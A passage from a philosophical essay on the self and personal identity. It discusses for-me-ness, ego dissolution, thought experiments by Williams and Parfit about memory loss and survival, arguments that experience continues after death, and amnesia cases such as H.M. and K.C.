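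The comparison shows that conscious states differ from unconscious ones, which hardly anybody denies. The claim that "me" is part of what the difference feels like goes further. Zahavi and Kriegel distinguish the mere fact that an experience occurs in someone from a felt quality of being for someone, and they defend the felt quality. Guillot (2017) illustrates the idea's appeal by contrasting a sentence about a fragrance with an experience of it. The sentence can exist without affecting anyone, whereas the experience makes the state of the person smelling it a fragrant and pleasant one to be in. But one can agree that the experience affects her and still doubt that it includes any awareness of *her*. Howell and Thompson (2016), in *Phenomenally Mine*, conclude that the plausible senses of "me-ness" are much thinner than its defenders often seem to claim.

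Metzinger has come to doubt that introspection could settle the matter. In *Splendor and misery of self-models* (2018), an interview with Jakub Limanowski and Raphaël Millière, he compares it to checking whether the light in a refrigerator goes out when you shut the door, since the light is on every time you open the door to look. If you look inward for a bare sense of self, the effort of attending makes you feel like someone who is attending. This is equally a problem for Zahavi, who relies on our noticing for-me-ness, and for anyone who has looked carefully and found none.

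Even if Zahavi is right that all your experiences share this quality, something else has to make them one person's. Zahavi (2018) uses the quality to argue against Galen Strawson, who holds that every unbroken experience has its own short-lived experiencer. On Zahavi's view, the minimal self is not tied to any particular experience, and many changing experiences can share it. But experiences can share a quality just by being alike, as two white billiard balls do. A stranger's experiences are for her just as yours are for you, and the description of for-me-ness fits hers exactly as it fits yours. If your experiences on Monday and Tuesday both have this quality, that only makes them alike.

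### When the sense of self fades

Some people report having had experiences with no sense of self. If they are right, not every experience has for-me-ness, at least in any sense strong enough to notice.

Metzinger first relied on the case of schizophrenia, in which some patients say that thoughts in their minds are not theirs and that someone else has inserted them. Zahavi and Kriegel answer that a patient who complains of this knows whose mind the thoughts are in, since otherwise she would have nothing to complain about. What she has lost, on one common account, is the sense of being the one who does the thinking. This seems right, but it shows only that she knows where the thoughts occur, not that each of them still has a felt quality of being for her, which was the point at issue.

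People with depersonalisation feel detached from their own thoughts, feelings or bodies. The usual questionnaire, the 29-item Cambridge Depersonalisation Scale, asks how often and for how long people have felt, for instance, like a detached observer of themselves. Albahari takes such cases to show that experiences can appear to someone without feeling like that person's own. But patients typically describe these experiences with "as if", and many find them very distressing, so they haven't stopped feeling like someone. Albahari's strongest example, a total depersonalisation that leaves no trace of "me", is hypothetical. She also mentions epileptic automatism, in which a person having a seizure may walk about and respond to things. It is hard to learn much from these seizures, because people usually remember nothing afterwards and may not have been conscious.

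Psychedelic drugs produce more dramatic reports. In 2016 Matthew Nour and colleagues published the Ego-Dissolution Inventory, which has eight statements that people rate on a sliding scale. They tested it online with 691 people, who described 1,828 drug experiences, 1,043 with psychedelics. Scores rose with the dose of a psychedelic (a correlation of 0.37, where 1 would be perfect) but hardly at all with the dose of cocaine or alcohol. So the scale measures something that psychedelics do in particular.

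It is less clear what the eight statements measure. Four concern the loss or dissolution of the self. The other four are about feeling at one with the universe, feeling union with others, feeling less important, and being less absorbed in one's own concerns. You could agree fully with those four while watching a sunset and still have a sense of self. Someone who gave full marks to the first four and none to the others would score half, and so would someone who did the reverse. Few people answer like that, because the eight ratings rose and fell together in the data, but we can't tell from a total score whether anyone's sense of self was wholly absent. The volunteers were also remembering trips, some perhaps from long ago, and had chosen to take the survey.

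Henriksen and Parnas (2019), in *Experiences without for-me-ness?*, re-examine the psychiatric and psychedelic cases and treat them only as alleged counterexamples. Defenders of Zahavi can always say that only a thicker self dissolved, one made up of a person's life story, plans and bodily boundaries, and that the experience was still for someone. They may be right, but if every experience a person can report counts as having been for that person, then no report could be evidence for or against the view.

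### Reports of pure awareness

Meditators sometimes describe something even barer, being awake and aware but aware of nothing in particular. Metzinger has made the largest attempt to collect these reports. In 2021 he and Alex Gamma published the results of a 92-question online survey, which received 3,627 responses, 1,403 of them usable. According to New Books Network's *The Elephant and the Blind*, which introduces Metzinger's 2024 book of the same title, the survey covered 57 countries and the book contains more than 500 first-person reports. Metzinger hopes that such states will show what consciousness is like at its simplest.

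The collection shows that many people, in many places, describe awareness without an ego. It can't show how common the experience is, because people who had never had it had little reason to answer. The participants were also familiar with theories of the self. The techniques they practised most, Vipassana (44%) and Zen (35%), come from Buddhism, which teaches that there is no lasting self. A Zen student who has spent twenty years hoping to see that the self is an illusion may be more likely to describe a quiet half hour as an experience without a self. *The Quality of Consciousness*, a review of the book, notes that the survey was also anonymous, so nobody could ask the participants what they meant.

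Laboratory work can remove some of these weaknesses. In 2024 Fynn-Mathis Trautwein and colleagues asked 46 long-term meditators to weaken their sense of being an embodied self while a scanner recorded their brains' magnetic fields, and then interviewed them in depth. Fast rhythms called beta waves weakened in an area near the midline at the back of the brain. Most of this effect came from the participants who described the most radical changes, such as losing any sense of acting or of looking out from a particular place. The brain changes correlated with what people said in the interviews, but not with their answers to standard questionnaires. That is good evidence that the interview reports reflected something real, and a reason to be wary of surveys. The scans still can't show whether the sense of self had vanished or only faded.

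All these reports are made afterwards, and some philosophers think that this undermines them, because you can remember an experience as your own only if you were aware of yourself when you had it. But memory needn't work like that. You might remember a blue light and silence, with no trace of yourself in the scene, and infer that the experience was yours because your memories come from your own experiences. Some people with brain injuries remember events from their own lives without feeling that the events were theirs. A more serious worry is that failing to remember a sense of self is different from remembering that there was none. If you recall a sunset but not your shoes, it doesn't follow that you were barefoot. Similarly, someone who comes out of deep meditation and finds no "I" in the memory may have had no sense of self, or may have had a faint one and paid no attention to it.

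There is therefore good evidence that the sense of self can shrink a great deal while experience continues, but only suggestive evidence that it can disappear. If it can disappear, then feeling like a self isn't necessary for having experiences, and nobody can argue that a lasting self must exist because the feeling of one is always there.

Losing the sense of being a self doesn't settle whether there is still an experiencer. Suppose a woman loses all sense of being anyone for ten minutes while meditating, then gets it back. People with different views of the self can accept her report as she gives it. An animalist will say that the same animal was there throughout, since an animal can exist without feeling that it is anyone. Dainton will say that one stream of consciousness continued without a break. Swinburne can say that her soul was there but unaware of itself. Someone who thinks there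 is never a lasting experiencer will say that for ten minutes it stopped seeming as if there was one.

If she says afterwards that those ten minutes happened to her, most of us will believe her. In that case a feeling of "mine" can't be what makes an experience yours, because she had the experience without the feeling.

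## If every memory of this life were lost, would a later life still be yours?

We believe the meditator about her ten minutes because she remembers them. The girl with the burnt hand, who is born ten years after your death, will remember nothing of your life. Several philosophers have thought that this would leave you no reason to care about her, even if she inherited your body's atoms or your soul.

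The Roman poet Lucretius, writing in the first century BC, wanted to cure his readers of the fear of death. He believed that people, including their souls, consist entirely of atoms, which scatter at death. In the third book of *On the Nature of Things* he supposes that the atoms that now make you up will one day come together again in exactly their present order and form a living person. He thinks this would not matter to you, because death would have broken the chain of memory. He adds that it has probably happened before, perhaps often, since past time is endless and atoms move in every possible way, yet nobody worries about what happened to those earlier people.

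This is weak evidence, because people worry less about the past anyway. You may dread tomorrow's visit to the dentist and feel nothing about last year's, even though you remember it well. Lucretius also doesn't clearly deny that the later person would be you, since he says only that the later life would not concern you.

Locke makes a similar point about souls in his chapter on identity. He asks us to imagine a man who has the soul of Nestor, a king who fought at Troy, but is conscious of nothing that Nestor did. He thinks the man could no more regard Nestor's actions as his own than those of anyone else who ever lived. Sharing Nestor's soul would not make him the same person as Nestor, any more than having a few particles of Nestor's body would.

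Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz thought that souls never perish and that you could therefore never cease to exist. But in his *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686) he imagines you becoming King of China at once, on condition that you forget everything you had been, as if you had just been born. For practical purposes, he says, this would be the same as if you perished and a new King of China came into being in your place, and you would have no reason to want it. He concludes that immortality without memory would not be worth having.

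Leibniz's example is persuasive partly because he offers you something good. If you imagine accepting, you probably picture yourself astonished by the palace and sending for your friends, but you could do neither if you had forgotten your old life. You might be less indifferent if he had threatened you with something bad.

### A threat instead of an offer

In *The Self and the Future* (1970), Bernard Williams imagines that someone who has you in his power says he will torture you tomorrow. You are terrified. He adds that he will first make you forget this conversation, but that is no comfort, since you can still suffer torture you have forgotten to expect. He says you will forget everything else too. But you can imagine waking up after an accident in great pain, with no idea who you are, and you would not want that to happen to you. He then says you will have false impressions of a different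 past, so now you fear going mad as well. Finally, he says these impressions will fit a real person's life, because he will copy them from that person's brain. It is hard to see why this should make you feel any better.

Williams suggests that the fear rests on the principle that no psychological state can prevent you from feeling a future pain, except one such as unconsciousness, in which you can't feel pain at all. He doesn't think all fears work like this. If you are terrified of heights and will soon be on top of a mountain, you can stop worrying once you learn that someone will cure your fear first. Similarly, you have less to look forward to in seeing an old friend if you are going to forget the friendship. But torture is about equally horrible whatever your beliefs and character. This may explain why people react so differently to Leibniz's offer and the torturer's threat.

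Williams also tells the story in a way that supports the opposite conclusion. Two people, A and B, enter a machine that extracts the information from each brain and puts it into the other. Beforehand, the experimenter says that he will give one of the resulting people $100,000 and torture the other, and he asks A and B to choose selfishly who gets which. Suppose A wants the money to go to the person with B's body, and B wants it to go to the person with A's body. The experimenter does what B asked. The person with B's body, who has A's memories, complains that this is exactly what he had tried to avoid. The person with A's body congratulates himself on his choice.

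We would naturally say that A and B have swapped bodies. Smaller details support this. If A had a wooden leg, the person who now has A's body might say that he knew nothing about the leg when he agreed to the experiment and wants to go back. If A had hoped to escape his anxiety by staying with his body, the person who now has that body would say he never had that anxiety.

But the torturer was describing one half of this same exchange. If A has swapped bodies, he has no selfish reason to fear the torture of his old body.

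You might object that the torturer misled you by not mentioning the other person, who will have your memories and will therefore be you. Williams replies by adding the other person in two stages. Suppose the torturer first copies B's mind into your brain but leaves B unchanged. You still seem to have reason to be afraid. Now suppose he also copies your mind into B's brain. This makes no difference to what happens to your body, so it is hard to see how it could remove your reason for fear. The person left in your body is exactly the same in both cases, so if he isn't you in the second, he presumably wasn't you in the first. But nobody else had a better claim to be you in the first case, so you would already have ceased to exist. We would then have to say which of the earlier changes killed you, and few people would say that amnesia did.

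Someone could answer that you are whoever has the best claim to be you, and that the person in your body stops being you once a better candidate appears. Williams thinks lawyers could reasonably settle who owns property this way. But if you fear what will happen to the person in your body, he doesn't see how it could be rational to stop because people now have a reason to call someone else by your name.

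Williams still isn't sure what A should do. He suspects that the body-swapping story convinces us only because the experimenter arranged everything so neatly. The experimenter could equally have stopped halfway, or made two people with A's memories. Williams cautiously suggests that A should choose for the person with B's body to suffer, but admits that this would be risky.

### A third version of the story

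Carol Rovane and Tamar Szabó Gendler conclude from this conflict that our judgments about such cases are unreliable, while Theodore Sider concludes that there is no fact about whether identity depends on the body or the mind. Ninan (2021), in *Williams on the Self and the Future*, thinks they all overlook another way you can imagine the same procedure happening to you.

In Ninan's version, the torturer says that you will keep all your memories and your whole character but wake up tomorrow in an unfamiliar body with a different brain, and that he will then torture you. You would be frightened again, and the story makes sense, even though the machine does exactly what it did before. So you can imagine staying in your old body without your memories and character, or moving to a new body with them, although the facts about bodies and minds are the same in both cases. Ninan infers that thinking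 about the case from your own point of view supports the simple view, on which such facts do not settle who is who, rather than the view that you go where your body goes. He leaves open whether the simple view is true.

It also seems possible to imagine losing both your body and your memories. If the torturer says that you will wake up with neither and that he will then hurt you, you can probably understand this too and be frightened by it. This is very close to what the speaker told you about the girl. But if you can stay afraid through any change, as long as someone keeps saying "you", your fear is very weak evidence about which changes you would survive.

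Williams's own version is stronger because a living human being with a working brain is on the table throughout. An animalist would say that this is why the pain would be yours. That reasoning doesn't support the claim about the girl, who has a different body and no memories of your life.

### Parfit's row of switches

Parfit takes Williams's argument as an attack on the view that identity consists in psychological continuity. In his version, a surgeon operates on you while you are awake and in agony. The surgeon flips one switch that erases your memories, a second that makes you believe you are Napoleon and seem to remember reviewing the Imperial Guard, and a third that gives you Napoleon's character. You might be in too much pain to notice the changes. It is hard to believe that you would cease to exist halfway through and that somebody else would feel the rest of the pain.

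A defender of psychological continuity could point out that you would still remember the last few moments at every stage, so overlapping short-term memories would connect the whole ordeal. Parfit therefore adds a moment of unconsciousness just after the surgeon erases your memories. Most of us would still think you were the one who woke up in pain.

He then turns the story into a range of cases he calls the Psychological Spectrum. The surgeon now has many switches, each of which removes a few of your memories, adds a few that fit Napoleon's life, and slightly changes your character, perhaps making you more bad-tempered or less upset by the sight of people being killed. In the first case the surgeon flips none, and in the last he flips them all. It is hard to believe that flipping one more switch could decide whether you live or die. So you would apparently survive in every case, even the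 last, in which you have no psychological connection with the person who wakes up.

This resembles the ancient puzzle about a heap of sand. If taking away one grain never turns a heap into something else, a single grain must be a heap. We don't find this very troubling, because "heap" is a vague word and we could decide that it takes at least ten grains to make one. Most people are unwilling to settle "Will I be in pain?" by a decision like that.

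Parfit concludes that there isn't always a yes-or-no answer to whether you would survive. The row of switches, which replaces your memories and character little by little, suggests that an enduring brain is enough for survival. Reasoning in small steps about the Physical Spectrum, in which your cells are gradually replaced with exact duplicates, suggests that an enduring mind is enough. But the same reasoning about the Combined Spectrum, in which both body and mind are gradually replaced, implies that you would survive as a replica of Greta Garbo. If Parfit is right, Williams's argument doesn't show that you would survive the complete replacement of your memories and character.

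The difficulty with this view is that you might face an agonising operation without there being any answer to whether you will feel the agony. Williams had already argued that nobody could know what to feel about this. If you know that one of five people, including you, will be hurt, you can fear that it will be you and hope that it won't. If you fear some unspeakable horror, you don't know what will happen, but you know that it will happen to you. If there is no answer to whether you will be the one hurt, you can't feel either kind of fear. If you picture what the pain will be like for you, you are already treating it as yours, and if you refuse to picture it, you are treating it as someone else's. Parfit could reply that the truth doesn't have to fit the emotions we happen to have.

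At the far end of the spectrum, where the surgeon has flipped every switch, Parfit says we may call the resulting person you or someone else. Either way, he thinks the survival of your brain gives you no selfish reason to care about that person, because a brain matters only because it carries your memory, character and the rest of your psychology. If the surgeon will erase your mind painlessly and the resulting person's life will be much worse than no life at all, Parfit thinks a purely selfish person might regard this as no worse than a painless death.

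Parfit admits to doubts about his general view that will probably never go away. He compares them to the fear he feels when he looks out of a window at the top of a skyscraper, although he knows he is in no danger. But we can test a window by leaning on it, whereas the patient waiting for the surgeon has only Parfit's arguments for thinking that the coming pain need not worry him.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan has a view between these two. As Minemura (2026) describes it in *Identity, the badness of death, and a life-processes basis*, you continue to exist as long as your brain can produce consciousness, but how bad your death would be depends on how closely you are connected psychologically with the future you would lose. McMahan can therefore agree with Williams that the pain would be yours, and with Leibniz that it would be no great loss to miss a splendid future in which you remembered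 nothing.

Minemura argues that the two claims together give no stable account of what ultimately makes death bad. This does seem to be a problem, because if you should fear the torture of the person who has your brain after it is erased, it is odd that you should care so little about that person's happiness. Torture may depend less on memory than being a king does, but the same is true of the pleasure of a warm bath.

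### Thomas Clark's sleeper

Williams and Parfit both leave the patient's brain in place. Thomas Clark starts with a body too, but he tries to show that it isn't needed for experience to continue.

His article in The Humanist begins with a mistake that he thinks many non-religious people make about death. The novelist Anthony Burgess wrote of "the approaching blackness", and a man with AIDS hoped to be less afraid of falling into "an empty black abyss". But if you no longer exist, you aren't in the dark. Clark quotes Epicurus, the Greek philosopher whom Lucretius followed: "When I am, death is not, and when death is, I am not." His own argument is more ambitious, and goes roughly as follows:

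1. You never experience a gap while you are unconscious. You are talking to the anaesthetist, and the next thing you notice is the light in the recovery room. If technicians could stop all the processes in your body and restart them a million years later, you would not notice a gap then either.
2. Now suppose technicians do this to a man called TC, and that his memory and character change a little in the meantime. The man who wakes up, TC/mod, is surprised to find that he likes calf's liver, but it seems to him that he fell asleep a moment ago.
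3. We can imagine greater and greater changes, until everyone agrees that TC no longer exists and that somebody else, TC/rad, has woken up. No blank appears at any point along the way. TC never experiences one, and TC/rad feels, as TC did, that he has always been present.
4. Technicians could also replace TC's body and brain while he is unconscious. The result would differ very little from an ordinary death followed by an ordinary birth.
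5. So if TC simply dies and a new conscious being comes into existence later, there is no blank between them either, even if the new being has no causal connection with TC.

Clark concludes that when you die, you should expect the feeling of always having been present to continue in other lives, with other memories and personalities, rather than expect nothingness. He calls this generic subjective continuity, and says that nothing travels from one subject to another. He admits that it can seem "arbitrary, or simply false" to say that TC/rad's experience follows directly after TC's when memory and personality don't connect them.

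### Who comes next?

Wayne Stewart reached a very similar conclusion in *Metaphysics by Default*, an online book from 1999. He had not read Clark's article, as Clark explains in *A Notable Theoretical Convergence*. Stewart starts from William James's idea of a time-gap that the sleeper doesn't feel. In a passage quoted in Robert's *The Existential Passage Hypothesis* (2018), a man called Nicos dies, and his body can never wake up and end the gap. Nicos has also lost any means of noticing the gap, a loss Stewart calls "mortal amnesia". Stewart thinks the gap ends when another conscious being comes into existence. He calls this existential passage, "a natural relocation of the awareness of existence".

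Unlike Clark, Stewart specifies which body continues your stream of consciousness after you die. On Robert's restatement, it is the first body to become conscious after your death. If several people die before this happens, their streams merge into one. If two bodies become conscious at exactly the same moment, your stream splits, though Stewart thinks this is unlikely. If a newly conscious body doesn't continue anyone else's stream, its own starts from nothing.

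In a later paper, *The Existential Passage Hypothesis*, Robert (2024) restates the argument for this kind of passage. Suppose Alice is the only conscious being in existence. She loses consciousness and wakes up with no memories and a radically changed brain and personality. He thinks we would say her stream of consciousness continues. Now suppose Alice dies instead, and a man named Fred is conceived and becomes conscious. Robert sees no relevant difference between the two cases, because a stream without memories or personality contains nothing to show where it came from, so Alice's stream would be indistinguishable from any other to Fred's brain.

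This treats a stream of consciousness as something a brain receives, the way a radio receives a broadcast. If the brain instead produces the stream, then Alice's stream resumes, if at all, because the same brain is producing experience again, and Fred's brain doesn't have to distinguish between streams. Robert assumes that mental properties can't be reduced to physical ones. Even if he is right, they could still be properties of a particular brain, so it wouldn't follow that they can outlast it.

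Robert also thinks Stewart's rule is too narrow. If a body can receive a stream when it first becomes conscious, he sees no reason why it couldn't receive one when it *regains* consciousness. On his version, if a stranger comes out of a coma while you are unconscious under an anaesthetic, your stream continues as the stranger's. When you wake up, you may have someone else's stream together with your own memories, and nobody will ever notice. Robert accepts this. It would be more reasonable to take it as evidence that something is wrong with the argument, since the argument would no longer explain even why the person in the recovery room is you.

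Stewart's rule has other problems. Stewart thinks passage could occur between extremely distant worlds, but according to relativity, the order of two events that are far enough apart depends on how the observer is moving. So there may be no fact about which body is the first to become conscious after your death. There may not be an exact moment when each body becomes conscious, either. Stewart also counts every species with a central nervous system, so your successor might well be a nonhuman animal, such as a fish.

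### What an unfelt gap can show

Clark published objections from two readers, Michael Shleyfer and John Urban, along with his replies. In *Commentary on "Death, Nothingness, and Subjectivity"*, Shleyfer, Urban and Stewart argue mainly about what it means for one person's experience to follow another's. Shleyfer thinks this makes sense only if the later person remembers the earlier experience. Without memory, a dead person's experience would have to continue either in some arbitrary creature or in everyone, and he finds both absurd. He prefers to say that a single experiencer has every life, in no particular order, which is close to universalism.

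Stewart replies that Shleyfer has confused the order of events with a record of that order. A man who can't form new memories still sees people and then speaks to them, although he soon forgets doing so. This is a good reply to the claim that experiences can't occur in order without memory. But the forgetful man's experiences all occur in one living brain, so we don't need his memory to know whose they are. Between two people, the order of events shows only that one experience happened later than the other. In that sense, everything anyone experiences after your death follows your last experience.

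Shleyfer also doubts that birth is much like TC/rad's waking up. TC/rad wakes with a complete set of memories and attitudes, while a baby becomes conscious gradually and will remember nothing about it. Shleyfer suggests that this may be why we feel we have always been here. If so, the feeling comes from the way human lives begin and gives us no reason to think anything came before.

Urban objects that awareness belongs to individuals and cannot pass from one to another. Stewart answers that the basic features of subjectivity, such as being aware of one's surroundings, are the same in everybody. That is probably true, but it shows only that people are alike. If someone smashes one of two identical billiard balls, the smashed ball doesn't continue to exist in the other. Urban also suspects that writers such as Burgess were only using poetic language for something that nobody can picture. Some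 of them may have meant only that their experiences would end, which is not a mistake.

Clark's idea has reached a wider audience since Harris (2021) discussed the possibility that death isn't the end of experience on his podcast, in *The Paradox of Death*. Ryan O'Shea, who presents a programme on extending human life, replied that TC never dies. If someone wakes up after a brain injury with a new character and no memories, he says, one consciousness has changed greatly, and no new one has replaced it. O'Shea thinks that if technicians replaced the brain, there might be a new consciousness, but it would not continue the old one.

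Clark could say that it doesn't matter whether TC survives, because there is no felt blank in either case. But the lack of a felt blank between two people doesn't connect them. Suppose that Anna dies in 1950, Ben is born in 1960, and Carla is born in 1970. Anna experiences no blank before Ben's life begins, and none before Carla's. There is also no felt blank between Anna and a man who died in 1700, or between Anna and somebody who was already forty when she died. So the lack of a felt blank can't be what makes Ben, rather than Carla, the person in whom Anna's experience continues. Clark mostly accepts this, since he says there is no need for a particular successor.

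The fact that no one experiences a blank after death doesn't show that experience continues. When the last conscious creature in the universe died, it would not experience darkness or a gap, yet no experience would follow. Clark says that subjectivity never stops "as far as it is concerned", but this would be equally true of the last creature, whose experience had stopped. Experience will go on after your death only because other people will be alive, a fact Clark himself calls mundane.

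Within one life, we can explain why the person who wakes up in your bed tomorrow is you without relying on the fact that you never experience a blank. An animalist can point to the living animal, Locke to consciousness of the past, and Dainton to capacities for experience that last through the night. Clark's argument removes all these connections and keeps only the fact that nobody notices being unconscious. To establish a real connection between Anna and Ben, he would need to say that they have the same experiencer, but he refuses because he sees no evidence of an eternal subject beyond particular conscious beings. Closer To Truth's *T. W. Clark's Content Hypothesis* reports that he does regard Zuboff's universalism and Kolak's open individualism as consistent with his view.

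So Clark gives you no more reason to expect the girl's burn than the pain of anyone else who is alive after you die. Stewart's rule gives you less reason, because she is born ten years after your death and more than a billion other babies will have been born in between.

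## What do amnesia and dementia show about memory and the self?

Leibniz's King of China and Clark's sleeper lose everything that connected them with their past. Brain damage is usually more selective. One patient may remember nothing he has ever done and still know which school he went to, while another may remember his childhood but not the doctor who left the room a minute ago.

To describe such patients, psychologists separate memory for episodes from memory for facts. Klein (2013) explains in *Making the case that episodic recollection is attributable to operations* that an episodic memory brings a sense of living through a past event again, whereas a semantic memory is knowledge without that sense. You may know that John Lennon was born in Liverpool in 1940, but you probably can't remember learning it. Semantic memories can also be about yourself, as when you know where you were born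 but don't remember the event. Skills, such as riding a bicycle, are a third kind of memory, because you can have them without being able to say what you know.

Doctors also distinguish retrograde amnesia, the loss of memories from before the damage, from anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new ones. Many patients have both. But *Episodic future thinking and future-based decision-making in a case of retrograde amnesia* (2017) describes a man, S.G., who after a cardiac arrest could not remember any event from his earlier life but could still form new memories fairly well. He is about as close as real cases come to the person in philosophers' stories who wakes up with no memory of the past.

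### H.M., K.C. and Clive Wearing

Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. until his death, had severe epilepsy. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of the temporal lobe on both sides of his brain, including tissue from the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form memories of events. The seizures became much milder, but according to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M*, he could afterwards hold on to new information for only about 30 seconds. *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* reports that he could not recognise the hospital staff and had forgotten that his favourite uncle had died three years earlier. His personality and general knowledge were unharmed. He could learn new physical skills, and he learned the layout of his house by walking from room to room every day.

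H.M. lived like this for 55 years. He had lost only some of his earlier memories, so on the memory criterion he was still the boy who had grown up in his parents' house. It is less obvious whether he was the man who had eaten lunch an hour before, since he didn't remember it. A defender of the criterion can reply that the man at lunch and the man an hour later both remembered being the boy, so both were the boy and therefore the same person.

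That reply doesn't apply to K.C., a Canadian who suffered widespread brain damage in a motorcycle accident in 1981, when he was about thirty. *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time* (Craver, Kwan and colleagues, 2014) describes him as completely unable to remember past personal experiences. He knew that he had finished high school, that he had visited New Orleans and that his brother was dead. When the researchers asked him to place 15 events from his life on a timeline, he put 10 in the right order, and four of the five he misplaced were events he didn't know about. But he could not remember what any of them had been like. The memory criterion implies that K.C. stopped existing at the accident and that new people then replaced one another in his body, which is much harder to believe than that the criterion is wrong.

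Psychological continuity does better, because nearly everything K.C. believed about the world one day he still believed the next. It is less clear how much of his psychology survived the accident itself, because his character changed. Before it, he was a daredevil who worked as a roadie for rock bands and drank a good deal. Afterwards he was calm and quiet, and *Memory as Social Glue* describes him as polite, friendly and rather reserved.

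When asked to describe his personality, K.C. also described the quiet man he had become rather than the daredevil, although he could not recall a single occasion on which he had been quiet. D.B., a 79-year-old patient, could not remember anything he had ever done. *Sameness and the self* reports that he nevertheless rated his own personality traits consistently on two occasions, and that his ratings fitted the way other people saw him, including his daughter, who lived with him and rated him on the same list. So people don't, or at least needn't, work out what they are like from memories of what they have done.

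Sacks (2007), in *The Abyss*, calls the English musician Clive Wearing's amnesia the most devastating ever recorded. In March 1985 a herpes infection of the brain left Wearing with a memory span of only seconds, but his musical powers remained intact. Craver and colleagues contrast K.C.'s calm with Wearing's dramatic gestures and loud exclamations, and point out that nobody has documented a typical "amnesic" personality.

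### Waking up again and again

Wearing filled his diary with entries announcing that he was now awake. He seemed to believe, minute after minute, that he had just regained consciousness. *Subjective experience of 'Stream of Consciousness Impairment' in three patients* (Servais, Gérard and colleagues, 2026) reports similar experiences in three more people. All three had severe amnesia after an autoimmune disease inflamed the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. None of them had been asleep, but one man said he felt as if he had just woken from a three-minute nap. A 54-year-old woman said, "I feel like I'm re-existing today", and added that she hadn't seen or heard from herself for a very long time.

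Servais and colleagues suggest that in these patients one conscious moment may fail to connect with the next. If that is literally true, a life like Wearing's would consist of many short streams of experience, which matters to Barry Dainton's theory that an unbroken flow of experience keeps an experiencer in existence. But the patients could talk and understand questions, so their experience must have held together for at least as long as a sentence takes. It may even have been continuous throughout, with the patients unable to remember that it was.

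These possibilities are hard to tell apart because the evidence is what three patients said in interviews. But forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because Servais and colleagues note that people with Korsakoff's syndrome, which also causes profound amnesia, don't typically say that they have just become conscious. H.M. did say that his condition was "like waking from a dream", but that may just have been his usual way of describing it.

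Clark's argument about death started from the fact that we don't notice gaps in consciousness when we are unconscious. These patients report a gap where, as far as anyone could see, there wasn't one. So whether a life feels continuous is poor evidence of whether it is continuous.

### Would you wait for the money?

The psychologist Endel Tulving asked K.C. what he would be doing the next day. K.C. didn't know. He said his mind was blank when he tried to think about it, and he compared this to "swimming in the middle of a lake", with nothing to hold him up. People who can't remember past episodes often can't imagine future ones either, and writers have described such patients as stuck in time.

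If that were true, K.C. should have had little interest in anything that would happen to him next year. Researchers can test this by asking people to choose between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later. Nearly everyone values a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, which economists call discounting. Someone who lived only in the present should discount future money steeply and take the smaller sum. Someone with no grasp of time might ignore the delay and always choose the larger sum.

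Kwan, Craver and colleagues (2012), in *Future decision‐making without episodic mental time travel*, found that K.C., who had amnesia, discounted future rewards about as much, and as consistently, as healthy people did. Kwan's doctoral dissertation, *Individuals with amnesia are not stuck in time* (2015), extended the test to six people with amnesia, including K.C., and 20 healthy people with an average age of 69.

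The later reward was $100 in half the trials and $2,000 in the others, and the delays ran from one week to ten years. For each delay, participants made six choices while a computer adjusted the immediate sum until they valued it as much as the later reward. Kwan compared each patient's overall discounting with the healthy group's, using a scale where 0 is the healthy average, most healthy people fall between −1 and 1, and higher scores mean more patience. K.C. scored 0.02 for the small reward and 0.34 for the large one. The other patients' scores ranged from −0.66 to 0.84.

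Healthy people differ a great deal in how patient they are, so someone with amnesia could have become much less patient and still score in the normal range. But if amnesia generally made people careless about the future, the six patients should have scored clearly below average as a group, and they didn't. Their scores average about −0.1 for $100 and 0.04 for $2,000. The rewards were imaginary, though Kwan cites several studies in which people made much the same choices when the money was real.

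Other tests support the same conclusion. On a questionnaire about attitudes to time, K.C. scored in the lowest 1% for living for present pleasure. People often prefer a guaranteed prize to a gamble with higher average winnings, perhaps because they expect to regret losing. K.C. was as prone to this as anyone else, although he couldn't think of anything he regretted.

The ability to imagine the future may still make some difference. Healthy people become more willing to wait for money if you first remind them of something they will be doing when it arrives, such as attending a granddaughter's birthday party. When Kwan tried this, K.C. was less responsive than about 95% of healthy people, but a patient called B.L. was more responsive than almost 90% of them. Another team had found no such effect in its amnesic patients, which Kwan suggests was because its reminders were less personal.

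The main finding has held up. Rosenbaum, Halilova and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Construal Effects Are Independent of Episodic Future Thought*, treat it as established that people with damage to the hippocampus will wait for a larger reward about as readily as healthy people, whereas damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, can make people abnormally impatient. They tested whether 21 patients, eight with hippocampal damage and 13 with frontal damage, think differently about near and distant tasks. Most people think of a task in practical terms if they are about to do it and in terms of its purpose if it is a long way off, so making a list is "writing things down" today and "getting organized" next year. Most of the patients did this too, and the exceptions were among those with frontal damage.

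The results are less clear for dementia. *Subjective Time in Dementia* reports that people with Alzheimer's disease or its milder forerunner who discount the future more steeply also tend to have lost more of their episodic memory and their ability to imagine the future. This could mean that memory matters after all, but Alzheimer's disease eventually damages much more of the brain than the hippocampus, so we can't be sure that memory loss causes the steeper discounting.

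Many philosophers have thought that we care about our own future partly because we can imagine it from the inside. K.C. couldn't imagine how he would spend the money, and when asked, he kept saying that he supposed he would "put it in the bank". Yet he chose as though he himself would receive it, and he knew in a general way that he had a future. So concern for one's own future can apparently survive without any memory or picture of one's own life.

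However, saving money may be only a sensible habit, which someone could follow without feeling the dread that Williams's torturer relies on. We would learn more by finding out whether a patient like K.C. dreads pain that he expects next week. Parfit accepted that people care about their future selves but questioned whether they have a *reason* to, and even dread wouldn't settle that question.

### The man whose memories were not his

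A patient called R.B. had the opposite problem from K.C. After a serious accident, he could remember his past in detail, but for months he didn't feel that any of it was his. He said that picturing himself on a beach with his family as a child was like looking at a photograph of "someone else's vacation". He could also see himself studying with friends in a lounge at MIT, but this felt like something his parents might have told him about their own college days. Other people confirmed that his memories were accurate.

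R.B. knew who he was. He told Klein that he was intelligent, shy and honest, and that he had no identity problem. His experiences since the accident felt like his own, and so did the fact that he had a degree from MIT. The feeling of ownership then returned for his older memories, one at a time and in no obvious order, until after perhaps eight months he felt that he owned them all.

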